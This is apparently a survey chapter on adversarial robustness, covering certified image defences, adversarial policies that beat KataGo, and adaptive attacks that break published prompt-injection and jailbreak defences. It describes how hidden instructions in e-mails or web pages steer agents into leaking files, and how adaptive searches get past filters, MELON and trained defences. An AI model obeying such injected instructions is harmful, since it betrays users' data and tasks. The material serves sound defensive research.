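The proof works because an attacker can change the picture but can't control the noise. A change of length d shifts the noisy copies by d/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, this lowers the leading category's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ) and raises another category's to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). In the example, a change of length 1 leaves the leading category with at least 63% and any other with at most 37%. Another category can draw level only if the change has a length of at least 1.16. These bounds hold for every possible attack, even if the attacker knows everything about the classifier except the random draws.

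The defender has to estimate pA by sampling. If all of 100 noisy copies get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 93.3%, which gives a radius of 0.75. If all of 10,000 copies agree, the radius is 1.60. Certifying one picture can therefore take thousands of runs of the classifier. More noise increases the radius for given probabilities, but it also makes the copies harder to classify. If colour values run from 0 to 1, noise with σ = 0.5 hides a lot of detail.

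The radius also covers only small changes when they are spread across the whole picture. In a picture with 150,528 values, changing every value by 0.8/255 exceeds a length of 1.16. Changing every value by 4/255, the usual ImageNet limit for adversarial training, gives a length of about 6.1. Attackers can also make larger changes that still look natural. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, cites Ghiasi and colleagues' "Shadow Attack" on certified defences. Such attacks do not contradict the proof, because they go beyond the radius. The proof also does not show that the original label was right, so a classifier that mislabels an unaltered picture may certify the wrong label.

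According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), no existing defence satisfactorily combines proof, practical robustness and the ability to protect large models against the range of attacks they face in use.

### Models that change after deployment

Robustness tests usually start from randomly chosen pictures and let the attacker alter each one. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, pointed out that a real attacker may also be able to choose the picture, and can reuse one that succeeds. Suppose a classifier mislabels 2% of ordinary pictures and an attacker may submit 10,000. On average, the attacker finds a mislabelled picture on the 50th attempt and can then submit it 9,950 more times, for an error rate of 99.51%. To keep that rate down to 5%, the classifier could mislabel only about one in 10,000 ordinary pictures.

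Adversarial training can make this attack easier. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison mislabels 6.4% of unaltered pictures, so an attacker would find a mistake after about 16 attempts, compared with 200 for the best ordinary model. Randomising a classifier's answers helps only partly, because the attacker can keep submitting any picture that the classifier mislabels more than half the time.

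Whether attackers can use this method depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Goodfellow gives the example of someone trying to get past a face-recognition camera by wearing glasses with a deceptive pattern. A guard may arrest anyone who fails, so the person cannot keep trying different pairs. Someone testing fake images on a website's detector can open anonymous accounts and try as often as they like.

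Goodfellow called any fixed model a "sitting duck" and proposed models that keep changing while in use. The simplest version, which he presented only as an illustration, stores every picture it receives and won't classify the same one twice. This stops exact repetition, but an attacker can add a little noise to each copy, and the rule may block many honest users who submit the same picture. An attacker with a copy of the model can also collect 10,000 different misclassified pictures in advance and use each one once. A serious defence would have to change unpredictably enough that an attacker's knowledge soon became useless, and would probably also need to limit the number of queries and reject doubtful inputs.

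The results so far are discouraging. In 2022, Croce and colleagues examined defences that adapt the picture or the model at the time of use, and Carlini and colleagues list nine of them as broken. These defences adapt to each picture rather than changing unpredictably over time, so their failure does not rule out Goodfellow's proposal. It does show that a defence can keep changing and still be predictable to an attacker who knows how it changes.

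### AI agents that write adaptive attacks

Tramèr and colleagues believed that people had to design adaptive attacks by hand, which implied that every serious test would need an expert's time. Five years later, Carlini and Tramèr helped create AutoAdvExBench, which measures whether AI agents can do this work. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and has to alter the pictures within a set limit. The attack succeeds if it reduces the classifier's accuracy to less than half its original level.

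The researchers searched more than 600,000 papers for defences and found 211 suitable papers with public code. They could run the code from only 46 of these, which gave them 51 working defences. They added 24 known defences that had been rewritten for a self-study course to make them easy to analyse.

In the first version, from March 2025, the best agent on the real defences used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51. Most of its failures came before the attack stage. It got 31 defences to run in the required form and obtained a usable gradient for 22 of them. A simple one-step attack worked on 13 of those 22, and a full attack on 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, mainly because the agents kept calling functions that version lacked.

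In the July 2025 conference version of their paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that a combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the course exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%. The models might have seen published attacks on some of the defences in training, but in the paper's first version, giving an agent the attack paper hardly improved its results. Current agents would probably do considerably better, since the models tested are now well over a year old and many of the agents' failures were ordinary programming problems.

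Even with an early agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an attempt cost $0.51 and succeeded on about 13% of the real defences, or roughly $4 in model fees for each defence broken. In 2026, other researchers had agents improve attacks on language models. The agents rarely produced new ideas, but they made progress by refining known methods. They made enough that the researchers want every new defence to face an automated attack like this. An inventor can run such a test before publishing, and an attacker who has the defence's code can run it for the same few dollars. A defence that survives may still fall to a better agent or a human expert.

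## KataGo trained against a known attack

The board game Go is a good test of whether a program can learn to withstand a known attack. The best Go programs play far better than any person. The rules restrict an attacker to legal moves and determine who won, whereas tests of image classifiers depend on a somewhat arbitrary limit on how much an attacker may change a picture.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board at the end. KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, became the strongest open-source Go program. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*). Shin started with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, and had five hours a game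 while KataGo had 20 seconds a move (羊城晚报, 2026, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*). Some years earlier, a Go expert had given a KataGo program a nine-stone advantage and still beaten it, using a strategy that another program had discovered.

### Self-play and a frozen opponent

KataGo's neural network suggests promising moves and estimates the chance of winning from any position. Before each move, the program uses the network to search possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. KataGo learns by playing against itself. After each game, training adjusts the network to suggest the moves that the search rated highest and to predict the winner more accurately.

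An idealised form of self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In practice, self-play prepares a program best for opponents that play as it does. KataGo mostly encounters positions that two copies of itself would reach. If neither copy tends to create a certain kind of position, the network gets little practice with it, and neither copy punishes the other's mistakes there.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program, the adversary, against frozen copies of KataGo that did not learn from the games. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. When the adversary planned ahead, it used this network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

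The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It tricked KataGo into passing while behind on points and won 99.9% of games against a version that did not search ahead. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that KataGo could pass only when passing could not affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

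They repeated the training against the patched program and obtained a second adversary with a completely different strategy. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits a move, a setting well above the best human level. It won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits a move, which would take over an hour a move on a powerful home computer. Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days on Nvidia V100 processors, just under 14% of Wang and colleagues' estimate for training KataGo.

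This adversary plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. KataGo beats professionals, so the adversary's success does not come from general skill.

### Cyclic groups

The second adversary starts by building a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a ring that Go players call a cyclic group. The adversary then surrounds the ring and gradually occupies the empty points next to it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which even amateurs find easy, but it plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates that KataGo has a better than 99% chance of winning, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

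Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games. Playing online without a computer's help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program run by someone else. This was the same program that lost despite a nine-stone advantage. Other people have since used the strategy against several leading Go programs.

### Three defences

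In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written cyclic positions. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as players found more examples. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further, and it again beat KataGo, winning 47% of games against a May 2023 version playing at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested newer versions and two other defences.

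The May 2024 version of KataGo never lost to the original adversary. After further training that changed its strategy only slightly, the adversary won 92% of games. It won less often when KataGo looked further ahead, taking 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

The second defence was nine rounds of adversarial training, a method also used for image classifiers. In each round, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest adversary, playing 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. At 256 visits, KataGo quickly learned to win over 95% of games against each adversary it trained on. But the last adversary, which KataGo had not trained against, beat the final version in up to 90% of games. It won 59% at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Even at 42%, an attacker who needs only one win has about an 80% chance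 of getting it within three games, if the games are independent.

Tseng and colleagues also trained two new adversaries that had no access to KataGo's intermediate versions. These adversaries won 81% and 91% of games against the hardened KataGo at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096, so the nine rounds provided some protection. The rounds also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The original version beat the hardened one in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

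The third defence used a transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local method of judging whether a group can survive, and that this method fails for large rings. A transformer can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one through self-play until it could beat professionals in two games out of three. The original adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, but after further training the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits.

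### The cost of attack and defence

The totals below include the training each program inherited from earlier versions. For the nine-round defence, the defender's total also includes the training of the adversaries it trained against.

| Defence | Games lost at 65,536 visits | Defender's training (GPU-days) | New adversary's training (GPU-days) | Adversary's cost as a share of defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
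| Known positions, May 2024 | 56% | 41,511 | 3,671 | 9% |
| Nine rounds | 42% | 28,296 | 7,337 | 26% |
| Transformer | 78% | 563 | 2,632 | 467% |

Tseng and colleagues measure a program's robustness by the least computation needed to train an opponent that wins a given share of games. An attacker who repeated the defender's training could win about half, so a 50% win rate never requires more computation than the defender used. The first adversary in the table needed much less. The transformer's adversary needed a far larger share of its defender's computation, mainly because the transformer had received so little training. Adapting the old adversary alone took 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the transformer's total. The transformer experiment is good evidence that convolution is not the cause of the weakness, but it therefore does not show that the attack takes little computation.

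For the first defence, Tseng and colleagues also report that the attack used 8% as much compute as the defence, counting only the new work on each side. Adapting the original adversary took about 1,450 GPU-days, while KataGo had used about 18,400 since its developers began adding cyclic positions. But nearly all of that compute went on ordinary self-play. If games from special positions took as much compute as the others, the patch itself probably took fewer than 100 GPU-days, far less than the attack.

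The nine-round contest gives a clearer comparison, because Tseng and colleagues recorded each side's compute separately. The adversaries used 5,114 GPU-days and the defences 282, so attacking took 18 times as much compute as defending. Defending against an attack takes little compute once the defender has examples of it. But an attacker who adapts last can still win, and one successful adversary can beat a fixed program any number of times.

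### Variants and new attacks

Training KataGo on known cyclic positions did not protect it against other cyclic positions or fix its weaknesses unrelated to cyclic groups.

The adversary that beat the May 2024 version made a larger, longer ring than the original adversary did. The last adversary in the nine-round contest tended toward a very small group inside the ring. People can defend against all these variants in the same way, but KataGo's network did not learn a general rule from its training examples.

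KataGo's developer offered a possible explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work by the research organisation FAR.AI. Cyclic groups differ in the size of the ring, the empty space inside it, the safety of the inner group and many other features, which combine into an enormous number of situations. Self-play produces plenty of ordinary fights between groups, which are just as varied, but few cyclic groups. What the network learns from ordinary fights does not seem to carry over to cyclic groups. An adversary probably finds one or two weak spots and has no reason to look for others, so training against it leaves the others in place.

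By contrast, the rule against early passing blocked the trick completely, because it banned the move the trick depended on in every position where the trick could succeed. The next adversary had to look for a different weakness.

Tseng and colleagues found another such weakness in the December 2023 version. In the "gift attack", KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, apparently to capture one in return. But a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and the adversary saves a group that had seemed lost. Training this adversary took 6% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits per move, but did much worse when KataGo searched further.

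KataGo's developer found that the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same when the repetition rule changed. The same arrangement of stones often occurs harmlessly in normal games, and the developer's best guess is that the network had learned to treat it as always harmless. Older versions of KataGo misjudged the positions too, so the patch for cyclic groups had not created this flaw.

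In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and from a recent cyclic adversary to its training data. By May, the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older cyclic adversary for another 293 GPU-days. This produced the adversary with the larger ring, which beat the May version.

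### Practice against a fixed program

These experiments gave the attacker unusually favorable conditions. The adversary could play unlimited games against a program that never changed, and could use that program's network to plan its moves. The operator of an online Go program could limit the number of games, block suspicious players or update the program. KataGo's history partly supports the objection that such attacks would be harder in practice. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weaknesses before they trained their adversaries.

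People can use the cyclic attack without this much access, though discovering it may have required it. Anyone can download KataGo and practise privately, and Pelrine then beat other programs without consulting their networks. People have also used the strategy against FineArt, a closed program from the Chinese company Tencent. The difficulty varies by attack. Against the December 2023 version, Pelrine succeeded with the larger ring on the third attempt, at 4,096 visits. Another cyclic variant took more than 20 attempts at 512 visits, and the gift attack worked at one visit but failed repeatedly at 256 and 512.

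Regular updates offer little protection unless they address the attack. One of Tseng and colleagues' cyclic adversaries kept beating successive versions of KataGo until the developer added positions from the adversary's games to KataGo's training. An operator who sees an attacker's games could do the same, but would still have to find the next variant before the attacker did.

### Possible repairs

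Tseng and colleagues suggest reducing the computation needed to find attacks, so that a defender can train against many more of them. This could help considerably, because finding attacks took up most of the computation in their nine-round contest. They would also like training methods that let a program learn the general idea behind an attack from a few examples, which none of their defences achieved.

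Another possibility is to replace ordinary self-play with training against a population of different strategies, or with methods like those of DeepNash, which plays the board game Stratego and was designed to approach a strategy that opponents cannot exploit. Tseng and colleagues also suggest updating the defender while attackers are still learning, much as Goodfellow proposed for image classifiers. They did not test any of these ideas on Go. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that new forms of adversarial training produced programs that were harder to exploit in much smaller games.

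Changing the network may still help somewhat. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers in a network trained on a million human games. On positions from 24 of the original adversary's games, the paper's measure of how likely the attack was to succeed fell from 70% to 24%. However, no adversary trained against the new network, and Tseng and colleagues' transformer had also looked fairly safe until an adversary trained against it.

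## Prompt-injection and jailbreak defences tested on fixed attacks

Developers train language models like Claude and GPT-5 to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to help anyway. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an e-mail, to turn the model away from the user's task. Prompt injection is most dangerous for agents, which are language models that can act through software tools. An agent that can read somebody's e-mail and send messages might forward private files to a stranger because an e-mail contained an instruction to do so.

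Databases once had a similar weakness. If a program pasted a visitor's text into a database command, the visitor could type a command of their own and the database would run it. Programmers fixed this by settling the structure of the command before adding the visitor's text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same fix does not work inside a language model because ordinary language, unlike a database language, has no grammar that separates commands from data. Models also learn to follow instructions wherever they appear. Most defences have therefore tried to make models recognise malicious instructions or ignore them.

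A static test of a prompt-injection or jailbreak defence uses a fixed set of attacks chosen before the attacker examines the defence, while an adaptive test lets the attacker revise the attacks to suit it. Both measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker achieves its goal. Most developers have relied on static tests, which need few resources and are easy to repeat.

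### Twelve published defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The researchers, several of whom had broken defences for image classifiers years earlier, argue that language-model defences are now tested less well than image defences were a decade ago, because developers mostly reuse old attacks or run general-purpose ones without adapting them to the defence.

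The twelve defences belong to four families. One family, prompting defences, adds text to the model's input. Spotlighting marks where each passage comes from, so the model can distinguish the user's instructions from outside material. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material. RPO searches automatically for extra wording that blocks a collection of known jailbreaks.

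Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks, in the hope that it will resist new ones. Filtering defences leave the model unchanged and add a separate detector that blocks suspicious text. Nasr and colleagues tested four such detectors: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The first three are small language models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks.

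The last group of defences relies on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the outside text. If the model fails to repeat the word, it is probably following instructions in that text. MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless dummy request the second time. If the agent attempts the same action in both runs, the action probably came from the outside text rather than from the user.

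### What the attackers could see and spend

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack, choosing for each defence the ones they expected to work best. The first follows gradients, as attacks on image classifiers do, and needs access to the model's internal values. They used it only on RPO, because small changes of wording affect language models unpredictably, which makes gradients unreliable. For the second, they used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, which was given the inventors' description of the defence and made 32 series of five attempts on each task. The third was an automated search in which a language model used the results of earlier attacks to propose new ones, for up to 800 attempts per task. The fourth was a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

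The automated attackers often had more information than an outsider would. When the search attacked a filter, for example, it received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. The researchers also assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power, because they were testing whether each defence could be broken rather than how many resources that would take.

### Results for the four families

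The researchers tested most of the prompt-injection defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks involving e-mail, calendars, chat and travel bookings. AgentDojo includes its own fixed attacks. The results below are for agents using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack figures cover 80 attacked tasks, and the last column counts only the tasks on which the search succeeded.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive search | Median attempts needed |
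|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

Spotlighting made almost no difference to an adaptive attacker, who needed a median of 14 attempts with it and 13 without it. When Spotlighting was combined with MetaSecAlign, a model that already resisted the fixed attacks, those attacks succeeded on only 1% of tasks, but the adaptive search still succeeded on 99%. RPO did no better against jailbreaks, and two attacks succeeded against it 96% and 98% of the time.

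Training on known attacks failed in much the same way. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search succeeded 96% of the time. The training did raise the median number of attempts the attacker needed, from 14 against the original model to 37. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded every time against StruQ and Circuit Breakers. Like the detectors for adversarial images that failed in 2017, these defences learned from examples prepared in advance rather than from new attacks on the current model.

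PIGuard resisted the search best, but an agent using it completed 39% of ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it. Many successful injections looked like routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate material.

Keeping MELON's design secret gave little protection. Even without information about the defence, the search succeeded on 76% of tasks with one model, because it happened to find attacks that worked only in the real run. The rate rose to 95% when the attacker knew MELON's design and had its code. The 95% figure is the one to plan for under Kerckhoffs's principle, which assumes that the attacker knows how the system works. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker could switch the model from one task to another about as reliably as with no defence.

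The results also depend on the underlying model. An undefended agent using GPT-5 Mini resisted every fixed attack, but the search succeeded against it on 75% of tasks. Spotlighting reduced this to 47% and PIGuard to 49%, so these defences may give a resistant model some extra protection. However, the search ran only once per task, and its results vary a lot from run to run. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise the rates for GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this.

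### People and automated search

Human attackers and the automated search faced the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on each combination, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. But up to about 500 people worked on each combination, and the search ran only once. The fairest comparison is with the three participants who tried all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

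The search therefore performed about as well as a capable individual, but a varied crowd found attacks that it missed. A defender who tested only with the search would have found a weakness in most combinations, but in the rest would have wrongly concluded that the system was safe.

Most human attempts failed. For one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. But participants still produced 69 successful injections against MELON across the models tested, so measuring only the average submission would have made it look more effective than it was.

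### Follow-up tests in 2026

The strongest current models resist old jailbreaks well. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests. Six fixed disguises, such as encoding the request or wrapping it in a role-play, worked in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. An adaptive search that needed no human expert succeeded on 8.5% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 5.0% for Fable 5. Franco counted a success only if at least four of five judging models, all from different companies, classified the answer as harmful.

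These percentages are not directly comparable, because the search could try each request several times. But the fixed disguises succeeded only 80 times in total on Opus 4.8. Even if each success was on a different request, they worked on only 1% of requests after six attempts at each, and the adaptive search worked on at least eight times as many.

Franco later tested the newer Fable 5.1, though not with the fixed disguises. The adaptive search succeeded on 8.8% of requests. A single persuasive rewording, with no feedback from the model, succeeded on 7.6%, compared with 0.4% against Fable 5. Fable 5.1 may be less resistant to persuasion, but Franco also used a newer attacking model, which could explain some of the difference. A static test that reuses old attacks also misses attacks that are new to the defender but not adaptive.

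*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark that Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, varied only the number of rounds and kept the attackers, the defending models and the 21 scenarios the same. Attackers succeeded in 0–1% of cases in the first round and in 8.3–19.0% within 15 rounds. Some of this increase may come from repetition rather than adaptation, because an attacker with an independent 1% chance in each round would succeed at least once in 15 rounds about 14% of the time. The defending models also had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not detect that an attacker kept returning.

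Results on the benchmark can also depend heavily on the attacker and scenario. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one did alone. Attacks succeeded at similar overall rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared static and adaptive prompt-injection attacks on seven of the twelve defences that Nasr's group had tested, counting only the most successful attack of each kind against each defence. With one small model, the average success rate rose from 21.7% for static attacks to 41.8% for adaptive ones. With another, it rose by 11.5 percentage points, and the average increase across the two models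 was 15.8 points. This probably overstates the effect of adapting, because the static attacks covered 420 cases and the adaptive ones only a subset of 40 that the researchers had selected as vulnerable.

The same researchers built a defence called RETA, which trains a model to check whether its next action follows from the user's request, rather than whether outside text looks malicious. They rewarded the attacking model for variety so that the training examples would cover many kinds of attack. RETA kept the average success rate of six adaptive attacks at 2.9% on one model and 3.8% on the other. This is more convincing than a static test, but the researchers ran it themselves, and inventors' own adaptive tests have often missed weaknesses in image defences. They also trained RETA on attacks against an earlier, frozen model, so the training did not include an attacker who kept adapting to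 the new one.

### Web agents that read screenshots

Some defences fail even against fixed attacks that differ slightly from the ones the defences' inventors used. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested agents that use websites partly or entirely through screenshots. The pop-ups used in the attacks looked like ordinary notices, and the harmful destination did not appear on the screen. Adaptive attackers, who could revise each page for up to ten rounds, succeeded about 92% of the time on average.

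That average is a poor measure of the effect of adapting, because the fixed pages already succeeded 89% to 92% of the time against undefended agents, and most of the defences barely reduced that rate. Several of the defences had stopped nearly all of an older benchmark's pop-ups, whose text openly stated their malicious purpose.

SnapGuard was the main exception. With agents that also read the page's code, fixed attacks succeeded against it 15.9% of the time and adaptive attacks 80.6%. Nearly all of its alarms had come from a check on image complexity, which the plain borders in the test screenshots happened to trigger. Blank borders had similarly made a detector for adversarial digits look better than it was.

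Zhang and colleagues then retrained another detector, WARD, on their own attack pages. It stopped every attack, but its false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for one type of agent and 76.7% for the other, apparently because it had learned to flag pop-ups in general. The attack success rates before retraining match those for the fixed pages, so this test also seems to have used fixed attacks, and an adaptive attacker might still have got through.

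### Fifteen attempts at the same agent

Anthropic now reports how the risk of prompt injection grows with repeated attempts. In the 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic used 1,130 attacks from a public competition. The testers chose attacks that had worked on several models. The table compares the reported chance of at least one success in 15 attempts with the chance if the attempts were independent, which is 1 − (1 − p)^15, where p is the chance of success in one attempt.

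| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts, if independent | 15 attempts, reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |

Rounding makes the figures that assume independent attempts uncertain for the two Claude models, but it cannot explain the large gap for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That gap probably arises because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose Sol is vulnerable in 22% of situations, where each attempt has a 14% chance of success, and completely safe in the rest. A single attempt then succeeds 0.22 × 0.14 = 3.1% of the time. Fifteen attempts succeed about 90% of the time in the vulnerable situations, which gives 0.22 × 0.90 = 20% overall.

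These invented numbers fit both reported figures, but so would other combinations. If the invented numbers were right, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds would be only 22%, compared with 96% if the attempts were independent. A company whose agent was in the vulnerable 22% would face a higher risk than the average.

An older model shows the same pattern over more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred.

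The attacks were fixed in advance, so the attacker could not learn from a failed attack and write a better one. An adaptive attacker might succeed in some of the situations where all 15 prepared attempts failed, so the gap for Sol does not mean that persistence is harmless.

The comparison between companies also needs some caution. Testers ran Anthropic's Claude models without extra safeguards, but ran rival models through their public services, which may have had some. This difference should have favoured the rivals, so it does not explain Opus 5's lead. The choice of attacks could matter more, because attacks that transfer well between some models may transfer poorly to others.

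Anthropic cites Nasr and colleagues as a warning against relying on static benchmarks, and the system card includes adaptive tests. In one, an attacking program made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5 in its reasoning mode, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and 13 scenarios had at least one success. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, about 27 scenarios would have had at least one. Against Opus 4.8, 7.03% of attempts succeeded, and 23 scenarios had at least one success. The attacking program had trained on earlier models, so an attacker who trained on Opus 5 directly might do better.

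In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) writes that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. Anthropic's figures support the claim about specific cases but cannot show whether general prevention is impossible. One of Schneier's readers objected that models built differently might be able to separate trusted text from untrusted text.

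### Opportunists and realistic budgets

Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are still useful because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attackers. Their results support this for only some filters. PIGuard stopped all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Protect AI's detector halved the attacks' success rate. PromptGuard lowered the rate only from 30% to 26%, and Model Armor only to 28%.

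In nine of twelve pairings of a filter and a model in the competition, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the filter than without it. This does not show that the filters helped attackers, because participants chose what to submit and may have learned from one challenge before trying the next. Still, given this result, a company should measure what a filter stops before relying on it, even if it expects only opportunists. It should also measure how many ordinary tasks the filter prevents.

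A stronger objection is that real attackers have less time and information than these tests allow. Anthropic makes this point about its own adaptive tests. An outside attacker usually does not know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Someone who hides an instruction on a web page may never find out whether an agent read it, let alone receive a filter's confidence score.

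The objection is weaker when the attacker can practise beforehand. Many agents are commercial products, so an attacker can open an account and test attacks on the same product, much as Go players could practise against a downloaded copy of KataGo. Zhang and colleagues took pages that an attacker had adapted to one agent and tested them on two others with the same defences. The unchanged pages succeeded 84% to 95% of the time. The first agent was very easy to attack, though, so attacks on more resistant agents may transfer less well.

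The search also did not need "unlimited computing power". When it succeeded against defended versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, it usually took between 14 and 46 attempts, and going beyond 200 seldom helped. An attacker with one untested attempt would succeed much less often than the 90% figures, but one who can rehearse for an afternoon may come close to them. A developer can therefore reasonably use a static test to estimate how well a defence will do against today's careless attackers, but not against attackers who have practised.

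### Limiting what an injected instruction can do

Another approach is to restrict what an agent can do even if its model follows a malicious instruction. Ordinary program code, which clever wording cannot affect, controls which actions the agent may take. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is a well-known example. Suppose a user asks an agent to send the latest invoice from their plumber to their accountant.

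1. A planning model reads the user's request, but none of the e-mails. It writes a short program that finds the plumber's latest e-mail, picks out the invoice, looks up the accountant's address and sends the invoice there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out these steps in order.
3. When a step requires understanding outside text, such as deciding which attachment is the invoice, a second model reads the e-mail. This model has no tools and can only return the information that the program needs.
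4. The interpreter labels each piece of information with its source and with the people who may see it. Anything computed from that information inherits the labels.
5. Before an action that could do harm, the interpreter checks the labels against written security rules. A rule might allow the invoice to go only to an address from the user's own contacts. If an action breaks a rule, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user for permission.

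An instruction in the plumber's e-mail to send the user's bank statements elsewhere does not change the plan, because the planning model wrote the plan without seeing the e-mail. The model that reads the e-mail cannot send anything. The attacker may still cause that model to choose the wrong attachment, but the attachment will go to the accountant.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, about one-twelfth fewer than the 84% an undefended agent completed. It also made the models read and write about 2.8 times as much text, which increases the running cost. PIGuard and Protect AI's detector stopped the Gemini agent from completing nearly half the tasks it could otherwise do, and adaptive attacks still got past them most of the time.

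CaMeL is less suited to tasks in which outside text has to determine the action. If the user says "read this e-mail and do whatever it asks", the agent cannot complete its plan before reading the e-mail. The usual solution is to ask the user to approve each doubtful action, but people who get many such requests may start approving them without looking. The labels also depend on knowing which text to trust. If a user pastes an attacker's message into a request, the system trusts it as much as the user's own words.

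Some attacks work without the agent taking any forbidden action. A poisoned document may lead the agent to write a misleading summary, which CaMeL does not try to prevent. The CaMeL paper also demonstrates two side channels, which leak information indirectly. For example, an attacker may be able to learn something private from whether a step in the program fails.

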